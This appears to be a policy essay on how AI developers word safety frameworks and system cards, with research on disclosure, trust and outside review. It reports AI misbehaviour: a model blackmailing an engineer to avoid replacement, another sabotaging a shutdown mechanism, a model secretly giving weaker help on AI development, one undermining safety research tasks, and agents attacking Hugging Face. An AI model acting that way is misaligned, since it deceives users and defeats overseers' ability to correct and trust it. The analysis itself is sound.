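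Two disputes show why a company might regret publishing a number. Gallagher describes both in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

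Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations still applied, and later told it that Google had done some additional ones.

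Both companies argued that they had followed their own rules. Google's wording told readers less, but it was much easier to defend, because people can argue indefinitely about what counts as "material", whereas anyone can see that 71.9 is more than 50.

A company can also write discretion into the policy itself. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI hadn't specified how much assurance its safeguards must provide, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

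OpenAI later relied on this kind of looseness in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Gallagher, it argued that certain safeguards were required only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Without such an evaluation, critics can't easily show that a model has this ability and that the safeguards were therefore required.

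Vague wording can also be honest. The same critique noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to models at "Critical", its highest capability level. Promising specific safeguards before anyone had designed them would have made the policy look better, but OpenAI would have been guessing.

### Silence and separate documents

When California passed SB 53, some people in AI safety worried that its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would lead executives to avoid the subject. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and reports, but no law makes their chief executives discuss catastrophe in interviews or blog posts, where saying nothing is the safest course. Defenders of the ban replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, and that detailed reports are worth more if lying in them carries a penalty. Anthropic's chief executive, at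 least, has continued to write publicly about the dangers of AI.

It is easier to observe companies moving their ambitions into a separate document, since Anthropic and OpenAI both keep a voluntary policy alongside the one they wrote for regulators. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI says its voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

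A company that had to choose between publishing an enforceable document and publishing nothing might well write a modest one. If it can also publish a voluntary document, it can state its higher ambitions there, but readers need to know which of the two they are reading. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon safety practices as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly dropped its promise to pause. The state could not have used SB 53 to enforce that promise directly, because it was in Anthropic's voluntary document.

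### Thresholds that cost too much to cross

Liability mostly affects how a company describes its conclusions. A costly promise can affect the conclusions themselves.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP, says this was happening under the old version. People generally understood the next thresholds to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protections in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

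An employee assessing a new model therefore knew that one answer could badly damage the company. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, and similar pressure to judge that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky had pushed for the change he was defending, so he had a reason to emphasize the old policy's faults. But admitting that its safety assessors were under pressure to find less danger doesn't flatter a company, and Williams and Freund agree that the incentive was perverse. They point out that using the old policy's escape clause would have created another perverse incentive, because Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that it was adding little to the risk its competitors were already creating, even if it was adding a lot.

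Karnofsky's solution was to separate describing the risk from deciding what to do about it. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to argue that it had met a standard. In a risk report, it only has to say how large the risk is, which he expects to be easier to do honestly. A company has less reason to distort its assessment when less depends on the result. But if reporting a high risk has no consequences, the company may carry on despite it.

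Anthropic's record fits his account fairly well. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that a model's risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic was willing to take this precaution when it could manage the required safeguards.

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the old policy, Williams and Freund explain, meeting even a lower threshold for automated research would have required an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy has no such requirement, so the declaration obliged Anthropic to do less. Other factors also contributed to the declaration. Anthropic's research had sped up, METR was examining its internal data, and the company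 was about to sell shares to investors who could sue over a misleading prospectus.

The August risk report fits Karnofsky's theory less well. In it, Anthropic judged that it was below a threshold that METR thought it might already have crossed, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. This could be an ordinary disagreement about difficult evidence, but removing the promise to pause doesn't seem to have made Anthropic's assessments lean toward caution.

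### The price of candor

A truthful statement can also harm the company that makes it. In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page system card for its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked at a fictional company and had access to emails showing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement.

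Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few options. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the card's statement that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", although they were more common than in earlier models. Headlines tended to omit this context. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, collected phrases such as "will scheme" and "resorted to blackmail". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) is a typical example. Some coverage did include the context, and Fortune (2025) described the test as "fictional and highly contrived".

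Anthropic was widely criticized on social media over another result, in which the model reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities. Some people said this would make users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman worried that other developers would respond by disclosing less. She noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late.

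Both happened before the blackmail headlines, so the headlines can't have caused them. Nobody seems to have shown that a company later withheld a particular result because of what happened to Anthropic. That would be difficult to show, since the evidence would be an omission. Withholding results is also risky, because outsiders may publish similar findings themselves. Within days of the Opus 4 coverage, the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in its tests, and OpenAI had no control over how that news came out.

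Anthropic kept disclosing awkward facts. In June 2026 it published a 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in which readers found that Fable 5 would deliberately give less effective help with building advanced AI models, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the restriction avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate" its terms of service. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

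Researchers were angry, and within days Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible. The public was better off because Anthropic had disclosed it, but the company got little credit for doing so. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the restriction wasn't in the model's documentation. Another developer could learn from this not to degrade its product in secret, but could also learn to leave such restrictions out of the system card.

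### Will system cards get worse?

Some people in AI safety expect system cards to deteriorate by default. Their argument has several premises:

- Models will become more dangerous, so a company that wants to call the risk low will have to stretch the evidence further.
- Governments will grow more worried and become readier to slow down a company that admits to a high risk.
- Falling behind will cost more as the race toward very powerful AI nears its end. Companies will then have more reason to keep officials, the public and even their own employees in the dark.
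- Outsiders will have less time to find mistakes before a catastrophe could happen, and more of the evidence will be secret.
- Companies will hand the writing to AI systems as soon as those systems are just about good enough, which may be when quality falls most. They may also test earlier versions of a model instead of the one they release.

The third premise is the most worrying, because a company with strong reasons to mislead could do so even with plenty of time and good tools. But the argument assumes companies will want to call the risk low. A company might instead want to show the danger is serious, for example to persuade a government to slow down everyone at once.

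Other factors push in the opposite direction. AI systems could repeat more experiments and read far more test transcripts than human staff can. As officials come to rely on system cards, companies may put more work into them, and outsiders will have more reason to check them. People who make the pessimistic argument therefore want more public criticism of system cards. They also want critics to be at least as hard on companies that publish nothing, because otherwise critics will punish companies for being candid.

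*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, is one of the few comparisons over time. It compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test questions that had leaked into its training data. The card included a finding by Britain's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers complained that Anthropic reported this and other declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

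That arrangement would suit a company worried about both lawsuits and headlines. The bad result is published, so it is harder to accuse the company of hiding it, but a journalist in a hurry may miss it. Simula doesn't claim to know Anthropic's motive, and it found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about leaked test questions and how its models compared with competitors'. This is some evidence that presentation has worsened, but not that disclosure has collapsed across companies.

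### Promises that made companies act

Reputation can also make a company do more than it otherwise would. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models are much harder to jailbreak for help with biological and chemical weapons than they would have been without something like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because the company had publicly committed to strong protection.

Besides the research, engineers had to fit the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests that the filters blocked, decided which customers should get exemptions, and made sure that partners selling access to the models used the same filters. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. A published goal gave them a reason to cooperate, and gave someone the authority to object if they didn't.

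Anthropic then wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought the protections met its standard. Karnofsky says that when staff later considered weakening a filter, somebody would often point out that they'd have to explain the change in the next version of the report. This accountability was modest, since the company could still make the change, but it apparently affected everyday decisions.

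The same policy was less successful with computer security. Karnofsky thinks it led Anthropic to build up its security team faster, but also to concentrate on a few measures against model theft, which may have taken effort away from less glamorous work. Nobody felt much urgency about the next level of protection, which seemed impossible to achieve in time. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's early success with its roadmap goal of finding jailbreaks automatically is consistent with this.

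He is also unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks was worth all the effort it received. A published promise can make a company work hard on something that may not be the right priority.

Companies also face pressure from being compared with each other. Before Anthropic launched Opus 4, one of its managers told Goldman that the company published its safety standards partly to put "pressure on all the labs". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has also committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. But companies can also follow a competitor that weakens its policy. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding anything like Anthropic's risk reports.

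### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI provided the best evidence so far against the view that companies will avoid finding that they have crossed a threshold that triggers burdensome requirements. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, on preliminary evidence, and it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements.

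OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. It also judged that the safeguards it had built in the meantime were good enough for release.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said its safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring its models added about 20% to the computing power the monitored work required. It also paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28.

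It's hard to say how much of this was due to the framework. OpenAI describes the two-week pause as a response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and it would have needed to secure its research systems even if it had never published a threshold. The work it stopped because of Astra's rating is better evidence of the framework's effect, but that stoppage was partial and lasted weeks rather than months. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy, and he could reasonably say that this slowdown was too small to prove him wrong.

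After the attack, OpenAI also needed to convince customers and officials that it could control its models. Later in August it asked California to expand SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year before, to cover monitoring during development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a software executive who thinks such rules may be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. If reputation and commercial advantage made OpenAI more careful, that supports the view that these pressures can improve safety.

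OpenAI could accept the rating partly because it decided for itself which safeguards were sufficient. It is also rewriting the framework now that its models are reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it has described so far are stricter, but a company has less reason to fear rules that it can rewrite when they begin to matter.

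OpenAI's openness may still cost it money. In the August 18 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Three months later, California sued the company, alleging, among other things, that it had failed to monitor its models continuously.

### A small model

Suppose a developer facing these combined pressures is deciding what to publish about how it monitors its models during testing. It could make a promise ("Next year we will monitor every test"), describe what it has done ("Last month we monitored 85% of our tests"), or say something vague ("We take monitoring very seriously").

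Readers' trust is worth $20 million to the company if it makes the promise, $12 million if it gives the description, and $4 million if it makes the vague statement. The company has a 20% chance of breaking the promise, and the description has a 2% chance of turning out to be wrong. Nobody can prove the vague statement false. If the company breaks the promise or the description turns out to be wrong, it pays a $1 million fine, the most SB 53 allows for one violation, and loses $50 million through damage to its reputation.

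The expected value of each statement is its benefit minus the chance of failure times the total cost of failure. The promise is worth 20 − 0.20 × (1 + 50) = $9.8 million, and the description is worth 12 − 0.02 × (1 + 50), or about $11.0 million, so the company publishes the description. The table changes one assumption at a time, with values in millions of dollars.

| What changes | Promise | Description | Vague statement | The company chooses |
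|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 | 11.0 | 4.0 | Description |
| The chance of breaking the promise falls to 5% | 17.5 | 11.0 | 4.0 | Promise |
| The fine rises to $100 million | −10.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | Description |
| The fine rises to $400 million | −70.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Vague statement |
| The reputational loss falls to $10 million | 17.8 | 11.8 | 4.0 | Promise |
| Readers trust all three statements equally, at $4 million | −6.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Vague statement |
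| Admitting to 85% brings $9 million of bad publicity | 9.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Promise |

A larger fine first discourages the company from making the promise, which may be good if the company was likely to break it. Only a very large fine makes it also drop an accurate description. Bad publicity for an honest description does slightly more damage than a $400 million fine, because the publicity is certain and the fine applies only if the description is wrong. Faced with that publicity, the company replaces an awkward fact about the present with a promise.

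A company that would lose little reputation by breaking a promise also makes one, but the promise isn't very useful. Suppose the company could spend $3 million on better monitoring and cut its chance of breaking the promise from 20% to 5%. With $50 million of reputation at stake, the spending raises the promise's value from $9.8 million to just over $14 million, so the company makes the promise and improves its monitoring. With only $10 million at stake, the spending would save less than it costs, so the company makes the same promise without improving its monitoring.

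The right to revise a promise has a similar effect. Suppose the company can withdraw its promise whenever it is about to break it, losing $15 million in reputation but paying no fine. The promise is then worth 20 − 0.20 × 15 = $17 million, and the company makes it without improving anything. If readers notice that the company can withdraw the promise and the value of their trust in it falls to $12 million, the promise is worth only $9 million, and the company is better off publishing the 85% figure.

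## Does more specific or more candid wording earn trust?

A company gains more from publishing an awkward figure if readers trust it more for doing so. In the closest experiments, which used news articles and health statistics, readers generally trusted a source about as much when it gave a range of uncertainty as when it gave a single number. They sometimes trusted it less when it said only that the number was uncertain. None of these experiments tested AI companies' safety documents, so the results may not apply to frameworks and system cards.

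### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should try to trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't. She thinks more trust is the wrong goal, because people who trust a swindler would be better off trusting less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the person communicating, from trust, which is something the receiver does.

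More specific or more candid wording gives readers a good reason to trust a company only if a company with weak safeguards would have been less likely to write the same thing. A company can quickly reword its published policy without becoming more trustworthy.

Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to have strong or weak safeguards. The developer writes, "We take safety seriously." Both kinds of developer write this, so the reader should still put the chance of strong safeguards at 50%. Now suppose the developer publishes a detailed test result, which 60% of developers with strong safeguards would do, but only 20% of those with weak ones, because their results would be embarrassing. The chance of strong safeguards rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If developers with weak safeguards could invent such results without getting caught, and 60% of them did so, the chance would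 go back to 50%.

Many readers would probably find the invented result as reassuring as the real one, so an experiment that measures only whether trust went up can't show whether the wording helped anyone judge the risk.

### How specific are the documents?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The total score gives equal weight to how a company identifies risks, measures them, reduces them and governs its own decisions. A company scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% if it described a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if its approach was exemplary. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

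Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company received on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%, triple the median but only a little over half of the maximum. Every part of it already exists in some company's framework, so a company would find it hard to argue that nobody could write a more specific one. Still, one company might not be able to carry out all of those practices together.

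The companies did worst on analyzing and evaluating risk. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

These scores measure what companies wrote, so they are a poor guide to how companies behave. Stelling and colleagues point out that a careful company with a thin document could score lower than a careless one with a detailed document. They gave Meta and Google DeepMind about the same score (21% and 20%), while AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI, the organization Stelling and colleagues belong to, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

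The top score went to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's RSP, written nine months before the company withdrew its promise to pause. A reader who trusted whichever company used the firmest wording would have trusted Anthropic, partly because of promises it later withdrew.

A framework can only describe what a company plans to do, but model cards and evaluation reports should contain evidence. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a project that runs standard tests on many models. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

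More than a quarter of the safety claims were unsubstantiated, though an unsubstantiated claim can still be true. These figures also may not apply to leading developers' system cards, because anyone can upload a model and its card to Hugging Face. The pattern is still worrying, because the claims that matter most if something goes wrong have the least support.

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues studied OpenAI's 60-page system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. Two of them identified 74 claims in the card, and a third expert helped settle disagreements. They then inferred from these claims 22 requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet.

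The card was very uneven. Twenty-nine of the claims concerned chemical and biological abilities, while the fairness requirement for GPT-5 rested on a single benchmark, with no definition of fairness. On users' emotional dependence on the model, OpenAI described planned research but gave no evidence of results.

Khuu and colleagues mapped the evidence step by step only for the chemical and biological claims. Half of that evidence concerned safeguards, so OpenAI's argument depended heavily on the safeguards working. The biological part drew on several kinds of evaluation, but the chemical part had only one threshold assessment besides the safeguard evidence. OpenAI also mentioned a test campaign with "12 independent PhD experts" in the card, but didn't name them or explain why not.

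This study covers one card, and the researchers had to infer the requirements because OpenAI hadn't written any. One of the 22 requirements is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities" within a defined scope. OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger, so this seems to be a misreading. If specialists who held about ten hours of meetings over the wording can mistake a danger for a goal, a customer skimming the card is unlikely to get everything right.

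### Numbers and caveats

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, on whether admitting uncertainty lowers readers' trust in a source. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures.

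Kerr and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, some saw a general caveat about uncertainty, and others saw neither. The table shows the difference in trust compared with those who saw neither, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers varied. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

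| Study | Statement of uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments combined | Numerical range | −0.15 | No clear change (−0.03) |
| | General caveat in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Numerical range | −0.11 | No clear change |
| | General caveat in words | −0.19 | −0.09 |

The pattern also held outside the laboratory, at least for ranges. In October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues varied a live BBC News article about unemployment and surveyed 1,531 of its readers. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

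Two other results give less reason to hope that candor will lead to better judgments. Adding only the word "estimated" did not change how uncertain readers thought a number was, so a company that calls its test results "estimates" probably tells most people very little about how uncertain they are. In an experiment where researchers halved or doubled the uncertainty around a figure, readers did not clearly see the figure as more or less uncertain. They noticed the range but may not have known whether it was wide.

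These sources were government statisticians and scientists, whom readers already trusted fairly well. Readers may be warier of an AI company describing its own product. Van der Bles and colleagues offer a little evidence on how wary readers react to stated uncertainty. People with negative views of immigration trusted official migration figures less than others did, but a statement of uncertainty affected both groups in much the same way. Skeptics of AI companies might likewise start with less trust but react no worse than other readers when given a range.

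Much of what companies write about AI risk concerns the future, and uncertainty about the future may affect trust differently from uncertainty about the present. Kerr and colleagues tested this with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, who read either current figures or forecasts for daily COVID-19 deaths. Giving a range did not clearly reduce trust in the number or the source in either case. Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either of their studies, although they note that some earlier research on earthquake and climate projections had found an increase.

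### What "very unlikely" means to readers

Anthropic called unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" in its August risk report. The United Nations' climate panel (IPCC) uses the same phrase for a probability below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities its authors had in mind. Only 4.6% of those with no guide to the terms gave a range for "very unlikely" that fitted the panel's definition, compared with 7.5% of those who could open the panel's table of definitions at any time.

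A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries. In every sample, readers interpreted the probabilities as closer to 50% than intended. According to Fordham University, the great majority read "very likely", which means over 90%, as around 70%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommends printing the numbers beside the words every time. In the study, this doubled the share of estimates for "very unlikely" that matched the panel's meaning, from about 16% to 32%, though two-thirds still did not match.

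If people interpret AI companies' wording the same way, they would often take "very unlikely" to mean a greater risk than the company intended. That is a problem for the company, but it wouldn't falsely reassure readers. However, the phrase can also hide a risk that readers would find alarming if they saw the number. For example, a developer using the climate panel's scale could call a 5% chance of catastrophe "very unlikely".

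How people read such words also depends on how severe a hazard's consequences are, according to *Verbal probabilities*. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One of them thought it could mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some forecasters may consider even a 10% chance high when the result could be fatal. Members of the public who used the warnings gave answers from below 10% to 100%.

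Two experts who work on AI catastrophes could easily agree that a risk is "low" while having different numbers in mind. Stating the numbers would expose the disagreement, which may be one reason to avoid using numbers. Many organizations also prefer words because a precise number can suggest more rigor than the evidence supports. A range avoids most of that problem. If Anthropic thought a risk was between 0.1% and 3%, it could say so without claiming to know more.

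### Do warnings make readers more careful?

Unlike a range, which shows how uncertain a figure is, a disclaimer warns readers about what the figure leaves out. The nearest experiments on AI disclaimers concern individual products. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge an AI tool that looks for skin cancer. Some participants learned beforehand that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the tool's answer. Other groups saw examples of its predictions without this warning, or no examples at all. Everyone then rated the tool's predictions in 15 cases.

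People who saw the warning judged individual predictions differently from the group that received the least information. But the warning did not clearly affect trust in the tool as a whole once Ventura and colleagues controlled for differences between participants, such as how readily they trusted AI in general. The cases people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust in individual predictions matched the tool's performance, while the different introductions explained about another 3%.

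Most people who use a chatbot see it behave well day after day, and this experience may shape their opinion of it more than any system card does. But they can learn almost nothing from it about the risk of a rare catastrophe, which they wouldn't expect to see in a thousand ordinary conversations even if the model were quite dangerous.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a test of a tool that warns people about risks while they use a chatbot. Participants became more cautious about particular answers, but their overall trust stayed largely the same. After the study, 27 of 45 said they were more careful with answers that came without the warnings, or trusted them less. Thirteen people in a follow-up described the tool as a reminder, a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net. Anyone who felt reassured took a disclosure as an assurance, much as people do when they see that a website has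 a privacy policy.

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less as a result, apparently because their work seemed less legitimate. A company that reports a failed safeguard is also admitting something awkward, so it might lose trust too. The result may not carry over, though, because readers may see a failed safeguard as a reason for concern and the use of AI as merely a shortcut.

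In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), forty participants read news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure that AI had helped, or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed disclosure. Readers checked the article's sources more often with either disclosure, and most often with the detailed one. The sample is tiny, so the result needs repeating. But a company that measured only trust would count the detailed disclosure as a failure, even though it prompted the kind of checking that disclosure is supposed to make possible.

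Consumers may not punish exaggeration much, either. In an experiment with 401 people (*AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025), participants thought worse of a company that falsely denied using AI, but false boasts about using it did not affect their judgments. Exaggerating a model's safety would probably bother people more than exaggerating how much AI a company uses, but companies still shouldn't rely on customers to keep competitors' claims honest.

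Some evidence favors specific wording. Boston College's *Using vague language diminishes CSR message credibility* reports that survey respondents found vague messages about a company's social responsibility less credible, and investors respond more strongly to specific risk factors than to generic ones. Neither group was judging claims about dangerous technology, but both results suggest that readers give somewhat more weight to a company's statements when they are detailed.

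### One sentence in three steps

A developer might write, "Our model is highly resistant to misuse for cyberattacks." A careful reader learns very little from this, because almost any developer could write it. Here is how the sentence might change as the developer adds a number, a condition and a stated uncertainty.

**With a number:** "Our model refused 970 of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks."

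A careful reader now has a claim that could turn out to be false, which is an improvement. But she should trust the model only slightly more, because she doesn't know how hard the requests were to recognize. If they were all obvious, 30 failures might even worry her. Ordinary readers would probably be more impressed. The evidence on vague corporate messages suggests this, and 97% sounds like a good mark.

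**With a condition:** "Our model refused 970 of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks when testers asked plainly, without trying to trick it."

The careful reader should now disregard the number when she thinks about skilled attackers, since the test didn't include any. She might think slightly better of the developer, because one that wanted to mislead her would have left the condition out. Ordinary readers are unlikely to reason this way, and many would probably remember the 970 but forget the condition. In the skin cancer experiment, people who learned about a limitation adjusted some of their judgments but not their overall trust, and the readers of news articles overlooked the word "estimated".

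A policy could state its uncertainty like this: "Our model refused 970 of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks when testers didn't try to trick it. We think it would refuse between 50% and 90% of requests from skilled attackers."

The careful reader should be much less confident in the safeguard, because up to half of the most dangerous requests might succeed. Her remaining confidence is better founded, and if her business depends on the model, she can add her own protections. She should also ask what the range is based on, since the developer hasn't described any test against skilled attackers.

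The developer could have reported a much more flattering uncertainty. If a model refuses 970 of 1,000 test requests, the standard margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 1,000), or about one percentage point. "Between 96% and 98%" would therefore be correct for plain requests like those in the test, and it would look candid and scientific. But it would leave out the only uncertainty that matters much, which is how often the model would refuse people who are skilled at getting around its safeguards.

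The experiments suggest that ordinary readers would notice the range of 50% to 90% and trust the figures slightly less, but their opinion of the developer would stay about the same. They might react similarly to a range of 80% to 90%. If the developer had written "no safeguard is perfect" instead, it would probably have lost more trust while telling readers less. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a general caveat reduced trust in a number more than three times as much as a range did.

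A company that cares about its reputation therefore has some reason to prefer the range, although its lawyers may worry that a specific figure is easier to sue over. But a reader can't tell from any of these sentences whether the developer ran the test.

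## What does outside verification add?

An outside reviewer can tell readers whether a developer ran a test, which they can't learn from the developer's wording. What else readers can learn depends on what the reviewer examined. The statement "Independent experts reviewed our report" would be true whether the experts had only confirmed that the report came out on time or had spent months with the company's data and agreed with its assessment of the danger.

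### What an outsider can check

An outsider can check whether a document exists, whether the company followed the process in it, whether the company's evidence is sound, and whether its conclusion about risk is right. Passing one check doesn't mean the company would pass the next. For example, a landlord may have a maintenance plan for his boiler but never call the engineer. If the engineer does come, he may test the boiler carelessly, and even a careful test can miss a part that fails months later.

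| What the outsider checks | Example from Anthropic | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The document exists | Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | Whether staff follow it |
| The company followed its process | A third party checks Anthropic's main procedures about once a year | Whether those procedures produce good evidence |
| The evidence is sound | METR criticized a staff survey in the February risk report | Whether the conclusion is right anyway |
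| The conclusion is right | METR agreed that the risk in that report was very low | Whether it stays right as models change |

In the RSP, Anthropic says its yearly check will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic could therefore pass the check with a risk report that followed every step but reached the wrong conclusion.

A reviewer can also accept a company's conclusion but reject evidence for it, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated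 answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model. Someone who heard only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would think the company had made a better argument than it had. The review did have some effect on the public report, since METR expected Anthropic to revise it along the lines they had discussed.

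Anthropic had also relied on internal tests and monitoring that it did not publish. In its updated review, METR said it had not assessed whether it was appropriate to omit this material. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in a risk report, which tells readers that something was removed, but a report with no redactions may still omit evidence that was never put in it.

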